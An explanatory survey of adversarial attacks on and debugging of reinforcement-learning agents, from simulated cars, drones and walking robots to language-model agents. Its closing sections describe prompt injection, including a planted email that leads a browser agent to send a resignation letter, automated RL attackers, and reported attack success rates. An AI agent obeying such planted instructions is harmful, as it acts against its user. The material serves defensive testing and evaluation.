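xSRL trains its critics after the agent has finished learning, so their values may not reflect how the policy chose its actions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, build the explanation into the agent instead. Their agent steers one simulated aircraft to a destination through traffic on fixed routes. One network estimates the value of each action for reaching the destination, and another estimates its value for safety. The agent rules out actions with below-average safety values and takes the remaining one with the highest total.

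In one example, another aircraft is nearby. The goal network favours accelerating to the left, the safety network favours turning right, and the agent accelerates straight ahead. If this led to a collision, a developer could see that the safety network had favoured a different action and that the agent had traded some safety for progress.

Separate values also let an attacker target either safety or progress. Wang and colleagues applied the timing rule by Lin and colleagues to the safety values. They attacked about 25% of the steps and caused as many collisions as when they attacked every step. Attacks on progress also increased collisions, but they made flights much longer, while attacks on safety hardly affected flight length. An increase in collisions can therefore have different causes, and a second measurement, such as flight length, helps to tell them apart.

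Wang and colleagues attribute the extra collisions under the progress attack to longer flights, which give the aircraft more chances to hit something. This may not be the whole explanation, because conflicts, in which aircraft come too close, also became more frequent. The study seems to count conflicts per step, since its conflict rates are lower than its collision rates. Longer flights alone would not raise a rate per step.

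Without an attack, this agent collided in 2.0% of tests with ten routes, compared with 11.8% to 15.0% for three alternatives. But it was the only agent that the timed attacks harmed much. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could use its accurate values to choose when and how to attack. If so, the other agents weren't necessarily more robust, since the attacker had worse guidance against them.

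Good explanations can help attackers. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), attacks do more harm when the explanations they use reflect the agent's behaviour more accurately. Wang and colleagues recommend making a controller's decisions explainable but hiding its internal design from outsiders.

### Finding the step that mattered

To find the cause of a failure, a developer first has to find the decisions that led to it. Cheng and colleagues describe two methods for finding them. StateMask trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this barely changes the final reward. The remaining steps are the critical ones. EDGE learns from recorded episodes which steps affect the outcome most. Its developers then tried random actions at the critical steps of lost games and stored any that turned a loss into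 a win. Each success also shows that the game could still have been won at that point.

The same idea works for safety. In an invented example, an observation attack on a car starts at step 40, and the car hits the rail of a bridge at step 60. The developer restarts the simulation from several earlier steps with the attack switched off. From each step, the target agent and a slower, more careful controller that gets the same readings each drive 100 times.

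| Restart at step | Crashes, target agent | Crashes, careful controller |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 46 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 64 | 2 |
| 54 | 97 | 96 |

By step 54, neither the careful controller nor the agent can save the car. At step 50, the careful controller nearly always saves it, but the agent usually crashes even with true readings. So there are two problems. The false readings bring the car close to the rail between steps 46 and 50, and the policy then fails to recover.

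*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) uses a similar test on policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. An attacker inserts a patch with a harmful pattern into the images, then removes it partway through the episode. The unchanged policy continues from wherever the robot is at that point. A patch with random content in the same place serves as a control, because any patch blocks part of the view.

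### Four possible causes of one crash

At step 50, the car is close to the rail, moving fast and heading slightly towards it. The careful controller brakes, but the agent accelerates. The developer checks four possible causes.

**Perception.** The agent fails to recover even when its readings are true, so false readings can't explain that failure, but it might misuse the true ones. *SAFE-RL* (2024) looks for the smallest change to an input that would change the agent's decision. If the car brakes when the reported speed rises by 30%, but doesn't brake however close the rail appears to be, its policy doesn't seem to use the distance to the rail. A test like this could also have exposed the fault in Kuutti and colleagues' highway car, which accelerated whenever the gap was long enough, even if the gap was closing fast.

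Developers can also test a suspected cause by hiding that input from the agent. In the game where a blocker makes a runner fall by lying on the ground, EDGE compared lost and won episodes to find when the blocker's behaviour misled the runner. Cheng and colleagues report that hiding the blocker at just those moments made the runner win much more often. This test gives stronger evidence of a cause than a map of which inputs seem important, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result.

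**Risk estimate.** The developer compares the critic's prediction with what happens in the simulator. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the restarts show that accelerating has an expected cost of about 0.64. If the critic predicts only 0.05, the policy was trained as if accelerating here were almost harmless. If the critic correctly predicts 0.64, the developer has to look elsewhere for the cause.

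**Reward design.** The agent may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Suppose accelerating earns an average reward of 210 with an expected cost of 0.64, and braking earns 180 with a cost of 0.02. If training subtracted a penalty of 100 per unit of cost, the scores are

accelerate: 210 − 100 × 0.64 = 146

brake: 180 − 100 × 0.02 = 178

Braking scores higher than accelerating under the designer's reward function, so the agent has failed to learn the behavior the designer intended. If the penalty were only 20, accelerating would score 197 and braking 180. The developer would then have to change the reward function, because even a perfectly trained agent would accelerate.

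**Missing training data.** The training records contain two million steps, but the car is moving fast beside a rail in only nine of them, and it never brakes in those nine. This could explain both the critic's error and why the rail has little effect on the policy's actions. When the records are too large to inspect by hand, a developer can use a method from Le and colleagues, who train five networks on the same data. If the networks' outputs for a state differ widely, similar states are probably rare in the data.

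This explanation is plausible but untested. To test it, the developer trains several copies of the agent further, with some episodes starting beside a rail, and gives other copies the same amount of extra training from ordinary starts. If only the first group learns to brake, and its critics now predict a high cost for accelerating, then missing data was probably the root cause and the wrong risk estimate was one of its effects. The first group also needs ordinary starts because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, agents that train only from critical states can overfit to them.

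They also describe influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example were given more or less weight. These might trace bad behavior to the experiences that caused it, although they have worked poorly on language models. Influence functions can't identify an experience the agent never had, so they wouldn't have found the problem here.

### Which agent in a team failed first?

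In a team, the first agent to behave oddly may be reacting to another agent's mistake. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, try to find the original source. They first check how each agent responds to a small change η in its observation o:

remainder = J(o + η) − J(o) − ∇J(o) · η

J is the negative logarithm of the probability of the agent's preferred action, so it rises as the agent becomes less sure of that action. The last term is the rise that the slope predicts. For example, J might start at 0.11 (a probability of 90%). If the slope predicts a rise to 0.13 but J rises to 0.69 (a probability of 50%), the remainder is 0.56, which suggests that the agent is in a fragile state. The method flags the first agent whose remainder goes well outside its normal range.

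The method then uses the critics to check whether a teammate caused the problem. The critics show how strongly each agent's action affects the others' expected reward, and whether the effect grows faster as the action moves further from normal. The method follows the strongest growing influence back from agent to agent until it finds no stronger source. In one test with five agents, the attacker changed agent 3's actions from step 5 to step 8. The first check flagged agent 1 at step 7, and the check using the critics correctly traced the problem to agent 3.

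The tests covered a navigation task with three or five agents and a StarCraft battle with three, each with two training methods. The first check alone found the attacked agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of episodes, and adding the second raised this to between 88.2% and 99.4%. When a teammate triggered the alarm first, the second check corrected the mistake in 40% to 71% of cases.

Shefin and colleagues also made the same harmful change at two moments in each episode, one where the critics showed a strong and growing influence and one where they didn't. Instability lasted longer after the change at the strong-influence moment in 71% to 82% of pairs in the navigation task, but in only 55% to 60% in StarCraft, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These tests measure how long a policy stays fragile, so they don't show whether the team broke a safety rule.

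Even a correct answer only identifies the agent to investigate. The developer still has to work out why the agent's mistake spread and whether the agent would make it without an attacker. The method also assumes that every failure starts with a single agent, so it could miss a second source if two agents made independent mistakes.

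## Do patched agents withstand a new attack?

A patched agent will usually survive the attack that exposed its weakness, but an attacker can adapt to the patch. A better test is to train a new attack against the patched agent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* for two policies that control ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One is a simple policy that walks without seeing the ground. A winning team used the other in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest.

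### A robot that falls the other way

The attack policy in this study learns to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ (hₜ − uₜ) ] − λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · …

Here uₜ is 1 for every step that the robot stays up, so the attack policy does best when the robot falls early. The hint hₜ grows when the robot tilts, its body shakes or its motors exceed their torque limits, so the attack policy can learn from a wobble long before it first makes the robot fall. An attack that only minimised the robot's own reward never made it fall.

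The last term is the smoothness penalty. W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights in each layer of the attack network, and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit. The product of these sums limits how much the attack's output can change when its input changes. With two layers whose sums are 3 and 2, a change of 0.01 in every input changes the output by at most 3 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.06. Without the penalty, the attack flipped back and forth between its strongest values. Real errors change more gradually. On flat indoor ground, for example, the error in the robot's estimate of its tilt drifted to almost 3° at its peak. The penalty makes an attack more similar to such an error, but it doesn't make the attack more likely to happen.

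In the first experiment, the attack policy could push the simple walker with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but sideways in only one direction. The attacks made the robot fall every time, while four standard push tests of the same strength caused no falls in 1,000 trials. Shi and colleagues then continued training the walking policy from its existing weights, with some simulated robots under attack and the rest facing the usual random disturbances. A second attack policy, which could push sideways in both directions, toppled the patched robot, mostly by pushing from the side the first had not used.

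That result is unsurprising, because the fine-tuning included no attacks from that side. A later, more informative experiment started with a policy trained only with pushes from roughly in front or behind. The first attack policy exposed the robot's weakness to pushes to one side. After fine-tuning, a second attack policy exposed the same weakness on the other side, and it took another round of fine-tuning to strengthen both. A patch trained on a single attack policy can therefore leave other weaknesses open, as KataGo's successive defences did.

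The competition policy was harder to break. It withstood false commands, false tilt readings and pushes on the robot's feet when the attack could use only one of them, but any two together made the robot fall. When Shi and colleagues used false commands and tilt errors on the real robot, it lost its balance with tilt errors of up to 3° but not with errors of up to 2°, as in simulation.

They then fine-tuned this policy with the learned attack in 5% of its simulated runs. New attack policies failed to topple it, in simulation or on the real robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5°. The patch hardly affected normal walking, as the average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second. The fine-tuning had included learned pushes on the feet, which the attack policy can't apply to a real robot, so the hardware test was easier in that respect.

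A pass or fail at one attack strength doesn't show how much a patch has helped, so for another set of policies Shi and colleagues lowered the attack's maximum force until the robot stayed up. The fine-tuned policy withstood larger forces than the original, notably on uneven ground, but a strong enough attack could still topple it. Testing by hand would probably have missed these weaknesses, since only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics managed to topple the simple walker in the five minutes each was given.

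### More rounds, on humanoid robots

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) repeat the cycle many times in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (cited earlier as *Keep on Going*). They alternate between training an attack policy against a fixed robot policy and training the robot policy against the fixed attack. The attack policy is penalized for every step on which it attacks, so it learns to attack when the robot is vulnerable, such as when it first steps onto a staircase. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task.

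| Robot's training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The 95.7% would be more convincing if the robot had faced an attack policy trained from scratch after its last round, but the study describes no such test. In real-world trials over slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, the robot trained under attack succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the one trained with random disturbances. This is separate evidence that the training improved walking, but it doesn't show resistance to a new attack because nobody attacked the robot in these trials.

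The timing of attacks during training also matters. When the robot was attacked at every step, it became overcautious and lost more of its normal performance than when it was attacked only at vulnerable moments.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) follows a contest in which attackers and defenders keep revising their methods. The attackers falsify a humanoid robot's data and commands, and the defenders add checks to detect the falsified values. When the defenders lowered the maximum accepted tilt reading from 0.35 to 0.22 radians, the robot reached its goal in two of three attacked runs. Later attacks kept their false values just below the defenders' limits. Over the contest, the defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks that could stop an undefended robot.

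The checks themselves also seem to have done harm. Some attacks were too weak to stop the undefended robot, which reached its goal in all 10 runs against them. With the defences on, it reached its goal in only 14 of 30 runs. Perhaps the checks rejected good data along with bad, and a robot that stops for this reason may be safe but still fails at its task.

### Training a safe agent under attack

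The walking robots had no separate cost limit. Liu and colleagues apply adversarial training to agents that do, by changing the training problem to

maximise V_r(π∘ν)  subject to  V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ, for every attack ν within the budget

During training, the agent acts on false readings, but the consequences depend on the true state. The learner updates the policy, then the critics, and then fits the attack to the new policy. The attack budget starts small and grows, because a strong attack at the beginning could stop the agent from exploring.

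The next table compares ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agents with agents trained against the maximum-cost attack. Each cell gives the figure before and after adversarial training. The training and test budgets are the same, and the cost limit is 5.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | 184 → 0.0 | 184 → 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 79 → 3.0 | 79 → 13.5 |
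| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 66 → 2.2 | 121 → 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 39 → 1.4 | 89 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 24 → 0.9 | 20 → 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 67 → 1.9 | 81 → 9.0 |

The gains from patching are large, and every patched agent stayed within the limit under the maximum-cost attack it had trained against. But the maximum-reward attack pushed the patched agent over the limit in five of the six tasks. A developer who retested with only the maximum-cost attack would have missed these failures. Liu and colleagues prove that an agent that stays within the limit under the strongest possible maximum-cost attack is safe against every other attack of the same size, but the attack in these tests is only an approximation that looks one step ahead.

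The patched agents earn 10% to 56% less reward than the originals. In Car-Run, where the reward is mostly distance covered, some of the loss seems to come from driving more slowly. The maximum-cost attack raises the patched car's reward from 506 to 553, just below the 561 that the original car earned without an attack. This suggests that the attack only brings the patched car back to roughly the original speed, which is still under the limit. If so, the patch slows the car enough to withstand attacks of one budget, and a larger attack could still push it over the limit.

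How much reward an agent loses through adversarial training also depends on how much it earned before. On Car-Circle, FOCOPS agents earned 304 before adversarial training against the maximum-reward attack and 306 after it, while their cost under that attack fell from 49 to 0.8. Perhaps a car that has to resist these attacks can't earn much more than 300 on this task, and the PPO-Lagrangian car lost more reward because it started with more.

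*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) retests adversarial training with a new attack whose false readings build up over time. It also proposes its own patch, which trains a critic to estimate the worst future cost over all the actions an attacker could induce, and limits that estimate instead of the average cost. Two further constraints make the agent's rewards harder for an attacker to predict. The table gives mean episode costs.

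| Task | Adversarial training, maximum-cost attack | Adversarial training, new attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack | TCRL, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In every task, each patch does better than the other against the attack it was designed for. The paper's claim that TCRL cuts costs by up to 191 times comes from comparing it with an agent trained on random noise in the Car-Run task. In the same task, the cost is 0.4 with adversarial training and 0.2 with TCRL.

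There is also reason to doubt that the new attack's low costs against TCRL show the agent is robust. The attack is supposed to reduce the agent's reward while raising its cost. On Car-Run, it raised the TCRL agent's reward from 760 to 900 and added almost no cost, so it served its own aim worse than leaving the readings unaltered. The reward rose in the other three tasks too. Xu, Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of TCRL's strength, but it could equally mean that the attack's search failed against this agent.

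### Penalising a change of action

The second kind of patch doesn't let the agent act on false readings during training. The agent acts on true readings, and a penalty discourages it from choosing differently when a reading changes slightly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the MAD attack, devised this method for ordinary reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to safe agents. The training loss becomes

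loss = ordinary loss + β · D( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s̃) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, s̃ is the false reading that an attack finds near s, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training keeps the action probabilities at the true reading fixed and adjusts those at the false reading to match them. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with fixed variance, D is half the quantity that MAD maximises. Suppose a car steers at −0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.04. If a false reading changes the average to 0.1, D is ½ × 0.3² / 0.04, or about 1.1. If it changes the average to 0, D is 0.5.

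The penalty does not depend on safety, so it is the same for a harmless change of steering on an open road as for an equally large change beside a cliff. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the penalty worked fairly well on Car-Run. When the maximum-cost attack supplied the false readings for training, the attacked car's cost was about 3 and its normal reward fell only from 561 to 552. On Car-Circle, the same method kept almost all the reward (439 compared with 447), but the cost under attack was 91, higher than the unpatched car's 39.

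Some agents trained this way barely did their tasks. The maximum-reward attack searches for readings that lead to rewarding actions, and the penalty then trains the agent to respond to those readings as it would in a less rewarding state. Liu and colleagues think this misdirects the training. On Drone-Run, one such agent had a cost of zero under both their attacks and a reward of 0.4 or less, compared with 346 for the normal drone.

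### A safety policy that takes over

A shield leaves the task policy unchanged and checks its actions at run time. Rahman and colleagues build theirs, AdvEx-RL, in three steps:

1. They train the action-replacement attack policy described earlier and keep its critic, which predicts the future cost of each action.
2. They train a safety policy to behave as differently as possible from the attack policy, and to prefer actions with a low predicted cost.
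3. When the agent runs, the shield compares the critic's prediction for each action with a threshold. If the predicted cost is too high, the safety policy chooses the action instead.

In three simulated navigation tasks, some with altered physics, the shielded agent's Safety(%) stayed above 75% under attacks on its actions. The shield must have been able to override the attacker's changes in these tests, since it can't protect the agent if the attacker changes an action after the shield checks it.

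Step 2 relies on a theorem that moving a policy further from the attack policy makes violations less likely. The theorem assumes that the attack policy is optimal and that every state has at least one safe action. But it fails if a state has two different unsafe actions.

Suppose a car is driving between two walls, so turning left or right causes a crash and going straight is safe. A balanced attack policy turns left or right with probability 0.495 each and goes straight with probability 0.01. A one-sided attack policy turns left with probability 0.98, goes straight with probability 0.015 and turns right with probability 0.005. The two attacks are almost equally effective, with crash rates of 99% and 98.5%. The table shows how far three possible safety policies diverge from each attack policy.

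| Safety policy | Crash rate | Divergence from balanced attack | Divergence from one-sided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 45%, straight 10%, right 45% | 90% | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.70 | 5.30 |
| Always straight | 0% | 4.61 | 4.20 |

Changing from the first policy to "always right" increases the divergence from both attack policies, but also increases the crash rate. Its divergence from the one-sided attack policy is the greatest possible. The method therefore needs an attack policy that has learned every way to crash. Rahman and colleagues encourage this by rewarding the attack policy for varying its actions, which helps but doesn't guarantee that it learns them all.

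The preference for a low predicted cost can correct the mistake if it counts for enough. With a crash cost of 1, "always right" still scores 5.30 − 1 = 4.30 against the one-sided attack, compared with 4.20 for "always straight". With a crash cost of 10, "always straight" wins easily. (The combined formula that Rahman and colleagues print has a plus sign where the divergence needs a minus, so it would reward resemblance to the attack policy. Anyone who builds on it should check the sign.)

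Handing control back and forth can also cause deadlock. Suppose an agent's goal lies beyond a narrow gap. The task policy steers the agent toward the gap, the predicted cost passes the threshold, and the safety policy backs the agent away. The predicted cost then falls, so the task policy takes over and steers the agent toward the gap again. Rahman and colleagues point out that this may be acceptable for an expensive robot that can wait for rescue, but would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

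Rahman and colleagues found no deadlocks in 100,000 test episodes, but their detector looked only 20 steps ahead, so it could have missed longer cycles. Safety(%) would not reveal a deadlock either, because an agent that goes back and forth until time runs out scores 100%. They therefore also report Safety(%) multiplied by the agent's progress towards its goal, so an agent that stays safe but gets stuck halfway would score 50%.

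These tests changed the agent's actions, not its readings. An observation attack could mislead both the task policy and the shield, because the shield's critic would judge the action from the same false reading. A new attack on a shielded agent should therefore search for readings that lead the critic to rate a dangerous action as safe. Giving the shield a separate sensor would make such an attack harder.

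### Conflicting results for the same defences

Fan and colleagues used their attack, which is built from recordings of safe behaviour, to test defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives mean episode costs at a budget of 0.10.

| Agent | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Adversarial training, maximum cost | 65 | 43 | 108 |
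| Adversarial training, maximum reward | 67 | 29 | 210 |
| Training with random noise | 72 | 47 | 259 |
| Penalty, MAD | 56 | 15 | 29 |
| Penalty, maximum cost | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty, maximum reward | 31 | 14 | excluded (hardly did the task) |

These results almost reverse Liu and colleagues' ranking. The adversarially trained agents far exceed their limits, while the penalty with maximum-cost readings reduces the cost on Car-Circle by a factor of more than 100.

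The budgets explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues report training their cars with a budget of 0.05 and their drones with 0.025. If the released agents had the same training, Fan and colleagues attacked the cars at twice their training budget and the drones at four times theirs. The adversarially trained agents may have failed only because the attacks exceeded those budgets, so the results show that the protection can weaken quickly beyond the intended budgets, but not that the patches fail within them. Fan and colleagues also ran tests at 0.05, which would be a fair comparison for the car, but they report the defended agents' costs only at 0.10.

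On Drone-Run, adversarial training probably does not make the agent worse, although it appears to. As described earlier, the attack on the unpatched drone used a poor surrogate for its policy. When the attack used the real policy, the drone's cost rose to 267, which is higher than the cost of either adversarially trained drone.

The penalty's success is just as uncertain. The car with a cost of 0.8 seems to be the same type that Liu and colleagues' own attack drove to a cost of 91 with half the budget. Fan and colleagues' attack reached a cost of only 7.5 even when given the car's real policy, so it probably missed a weakness that the older attack had already found. They also tested only one agent of each type, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. On Drone-Run, the protected drone earned about half the normal reward (553 compared with 1,137), so it may have been safer partly because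 it flew more slowly.

Fan and colleagues also added noise or random behaviour to the recordings to try to stop the attacker from learning. On Drone-Circle this usually weakened the attack, but on Drone-Run it sometimes made the attack up to 25 times as harmful. Spoiling the recordings also doesn't remove the agent's weakness. When the attacker learned from recordings of unpatched agents instead, the attack harmed defended agents more than random noise did in 40 of 54 tests.

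### What a fair retest needs

The new attack has to be fitted to the patched agent. For attacks like those above, this means retraining the critics, the surrogate and any attack policy, since all of them were fitted to the old agent. Several attacks with different goals are better than one, because an agent can pass the maximum-cost test and fail the maximum-reward test, as some did above. Running the new attack on the unpatched agent is also useful. If the attack can't break an agent with a known weakness, its failure against the patched one is little evidence that the patch worked.

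The first budget to test is the one used in training, because the patch was meant to withstand attacks of that size. The developer can then raise the budget in steps until the agent fails, and do the same for the unpatched agent. For Liu and colleagues' drones, the tests would start at 0.025 and continue through 0.05 and 0.10. A patch that raises the budget at which the agent fails from 0.01 to 0.03 has helped, even though the agent still fails at 0.10.

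An evaluation needs to report reward beside cost at every budget, including zero, or an agent that does nothing will look the safest. Comparing the patched agent with an unpatched one that earns about the same reward also helps show whether the patch does more than slow the agent down. In Liu and colleagues' Car-Run results, the ordinary FOCOPS car earned a reward of 509 and had a cost of 27 under the maximum-cost attack. The adversarially trained PPO-Lagrangian car earned 506, and its cost under the same attack stayed at zero. The cars were trained with different methods, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that adversarial training did more than slow the car down.

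## Are language-model agents debugged in the same way?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. With tools such as a web browser or a command line, it becomes an agent that can carry out tasks for a user. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to make it better at following instructions and finishing tasks. At each step, the agent reads the result of its last action and chooses the next one, in the same loop as the driving car.

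| | Driving car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of all vehicles | The user's inbox, files and accounts, and the websites involved |
| Observation | Sensor readings | Web pages, files, screenshots and tool outputs |
| Action | Steering and throttle | A tool call, such as sending an email |
| Reward | Speed | Completing the user's task |
| Violation | Leaving the lane | A harmful or unauthorised action |

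The best-known attack on these agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. The agent should treat that email only as information to summarise, but the email and the user's request both reach the model as text. When the attack works, the model follows the planted instruction as if the user had written it.

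An injection changes the agent's surroundings, as misleading paint on a road does, rather than falsifying its sensor readings. An email containing an injection really is in the inbox, and the agent reads it correctly. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software or knowledge of its weights. The AI company Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's tests) that one instruction planted in a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. The danger is greatest when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf.

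### An attacker that practises

To find injections before outsiders do, OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used it against Atlas, a browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type. The attacker is itself a language model, and it works as follows:

1. It writes a candidate injection.
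2. A simulator runs the browser agent as though it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker reads the record, revises the injection and tries again, usually several times.
4. It commits to a final version. Training then reinforces whatever led to successful attacks.

The attacker therefore learns within each attack, from records that show why its last draft failed, and over many attacks, as its weights change so that its first drafts improve.

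The gradient search used on robots needs a score that changes smoothly with the sensor reading, and text doesn't provide one. The harm may also come only after a long series of actions, which delays feedback on whether the attack worked. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for its attacker partly because it can handle both problems. Most earlier automated attacks made an agent output a particular phrase or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

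OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers. In Casper and colleagues' football experiments, attack policies learned faster when they could read the target's network, which suggests that this kind of access can help an attacker a lot.

In the example OpenAI published, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply. A developer can use the record of such a failure to find the step where the agent switched from the user's task to the attacker's.

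OpenAI then trained the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released the retrained model to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve protections outside the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives with each task. When outsiders attack Atlas, OpenAI can imitate their methods and put them through the same process.

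OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before or after the patch. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the injection and warned the user, but that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. Resisting a known attack is weak evidence that a patch works, as the retests of KataGo and the walking robots showed. The success rates of new attacks on each patched agent, which OpenAI's process should keep producing, would be much more informative.

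### Training the defender and filtering its input

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to make its models resist injections. During training, it places injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, according to an account it published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It also employs people to attack its browser agent, and wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI, however, reports that its trained attacker found strategies that its human testers had not. Both companies may be right, because people and programs could be good at finding different attacks. If so, a developer should use both, just as it should run several fuzzers on a robot.

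Some of Anthropic's products add further protection with two filters, together called auto mode. One, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects each tool's output before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. The other blocks tool calls that look dangerous, much as a shield blocks a robot's risky actions.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat each filter independently. Suppose the probes miss 20% of attacks and the tool-call filter misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, only 2% of attacks will get past both. But an attacker can look for requests that neither filter flags, and as many as 10% of attacks could then get past both.

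OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. Logging out limits what a fooled agent can do, but doesn't make the model harder to fool.

### One attempt or a hundred

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. They may also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which can be far higher.

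Early browser agents were easy to attack. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its own agent succeeded 23.6% of the time, or 11.2% with added protections. By November, attacks on the browser agent with Opus 4.5 and improved filters succeeded 1.4% of the time. The attacker in that test combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

The same model did much worse on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The low rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The chance of success would rise even faster, to 38% and 99%, if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance. It probably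 rises more slowly because some scenarios are easy to attack and almost no attack works in others.

For Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios, in which attacks try to cause irreversible harm such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. The testers took the 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selecting ones that worked against several models. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

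Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but gave its rivals a possible advantage by testing the Claude models without extra filters, which the other companies' public services may have had. A bigger limitation is that the attacks are fixed, so they can't adapt to a model's defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that stronger attacks tailored to each defence get past defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites this work to warn that a model may do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

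### A stronger attacker changes the ranking

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports tests with two versions of Shade. The stronger version trained longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned in writing before acting.

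| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate against the earlier attacker and the highest against the stronger one. A developer who saw only the first column would have misjudged how vulnerable the models were and which was most vulnerable. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but in every scenario at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded.

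These percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, while a real attacker rarely knows the exact task and risks detection with every attempt. The earlier version's test was also too easy on the models in one respect, because Gray Swan trained that version against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. Some of its attacks may have failed only because they didn't suit the new models.

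The figures for Fable 5.1 also depend on a second model. When a filter detects a request related to cybersecurity, Anthropic's system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So a safeguard against misuse for hacking exposed the agent to attack by giving control to a model that was easier to hijack.

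The 2,826 failed attacks are some evidence that Fable 5.1 is robust, but they don't show that it would have resisted the attacks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8, which may have been more effective. Anthropic first included diverted requests in these tests in September, which probably also explains why the earlier Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.7% in September.

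### Coding, screens and browsers

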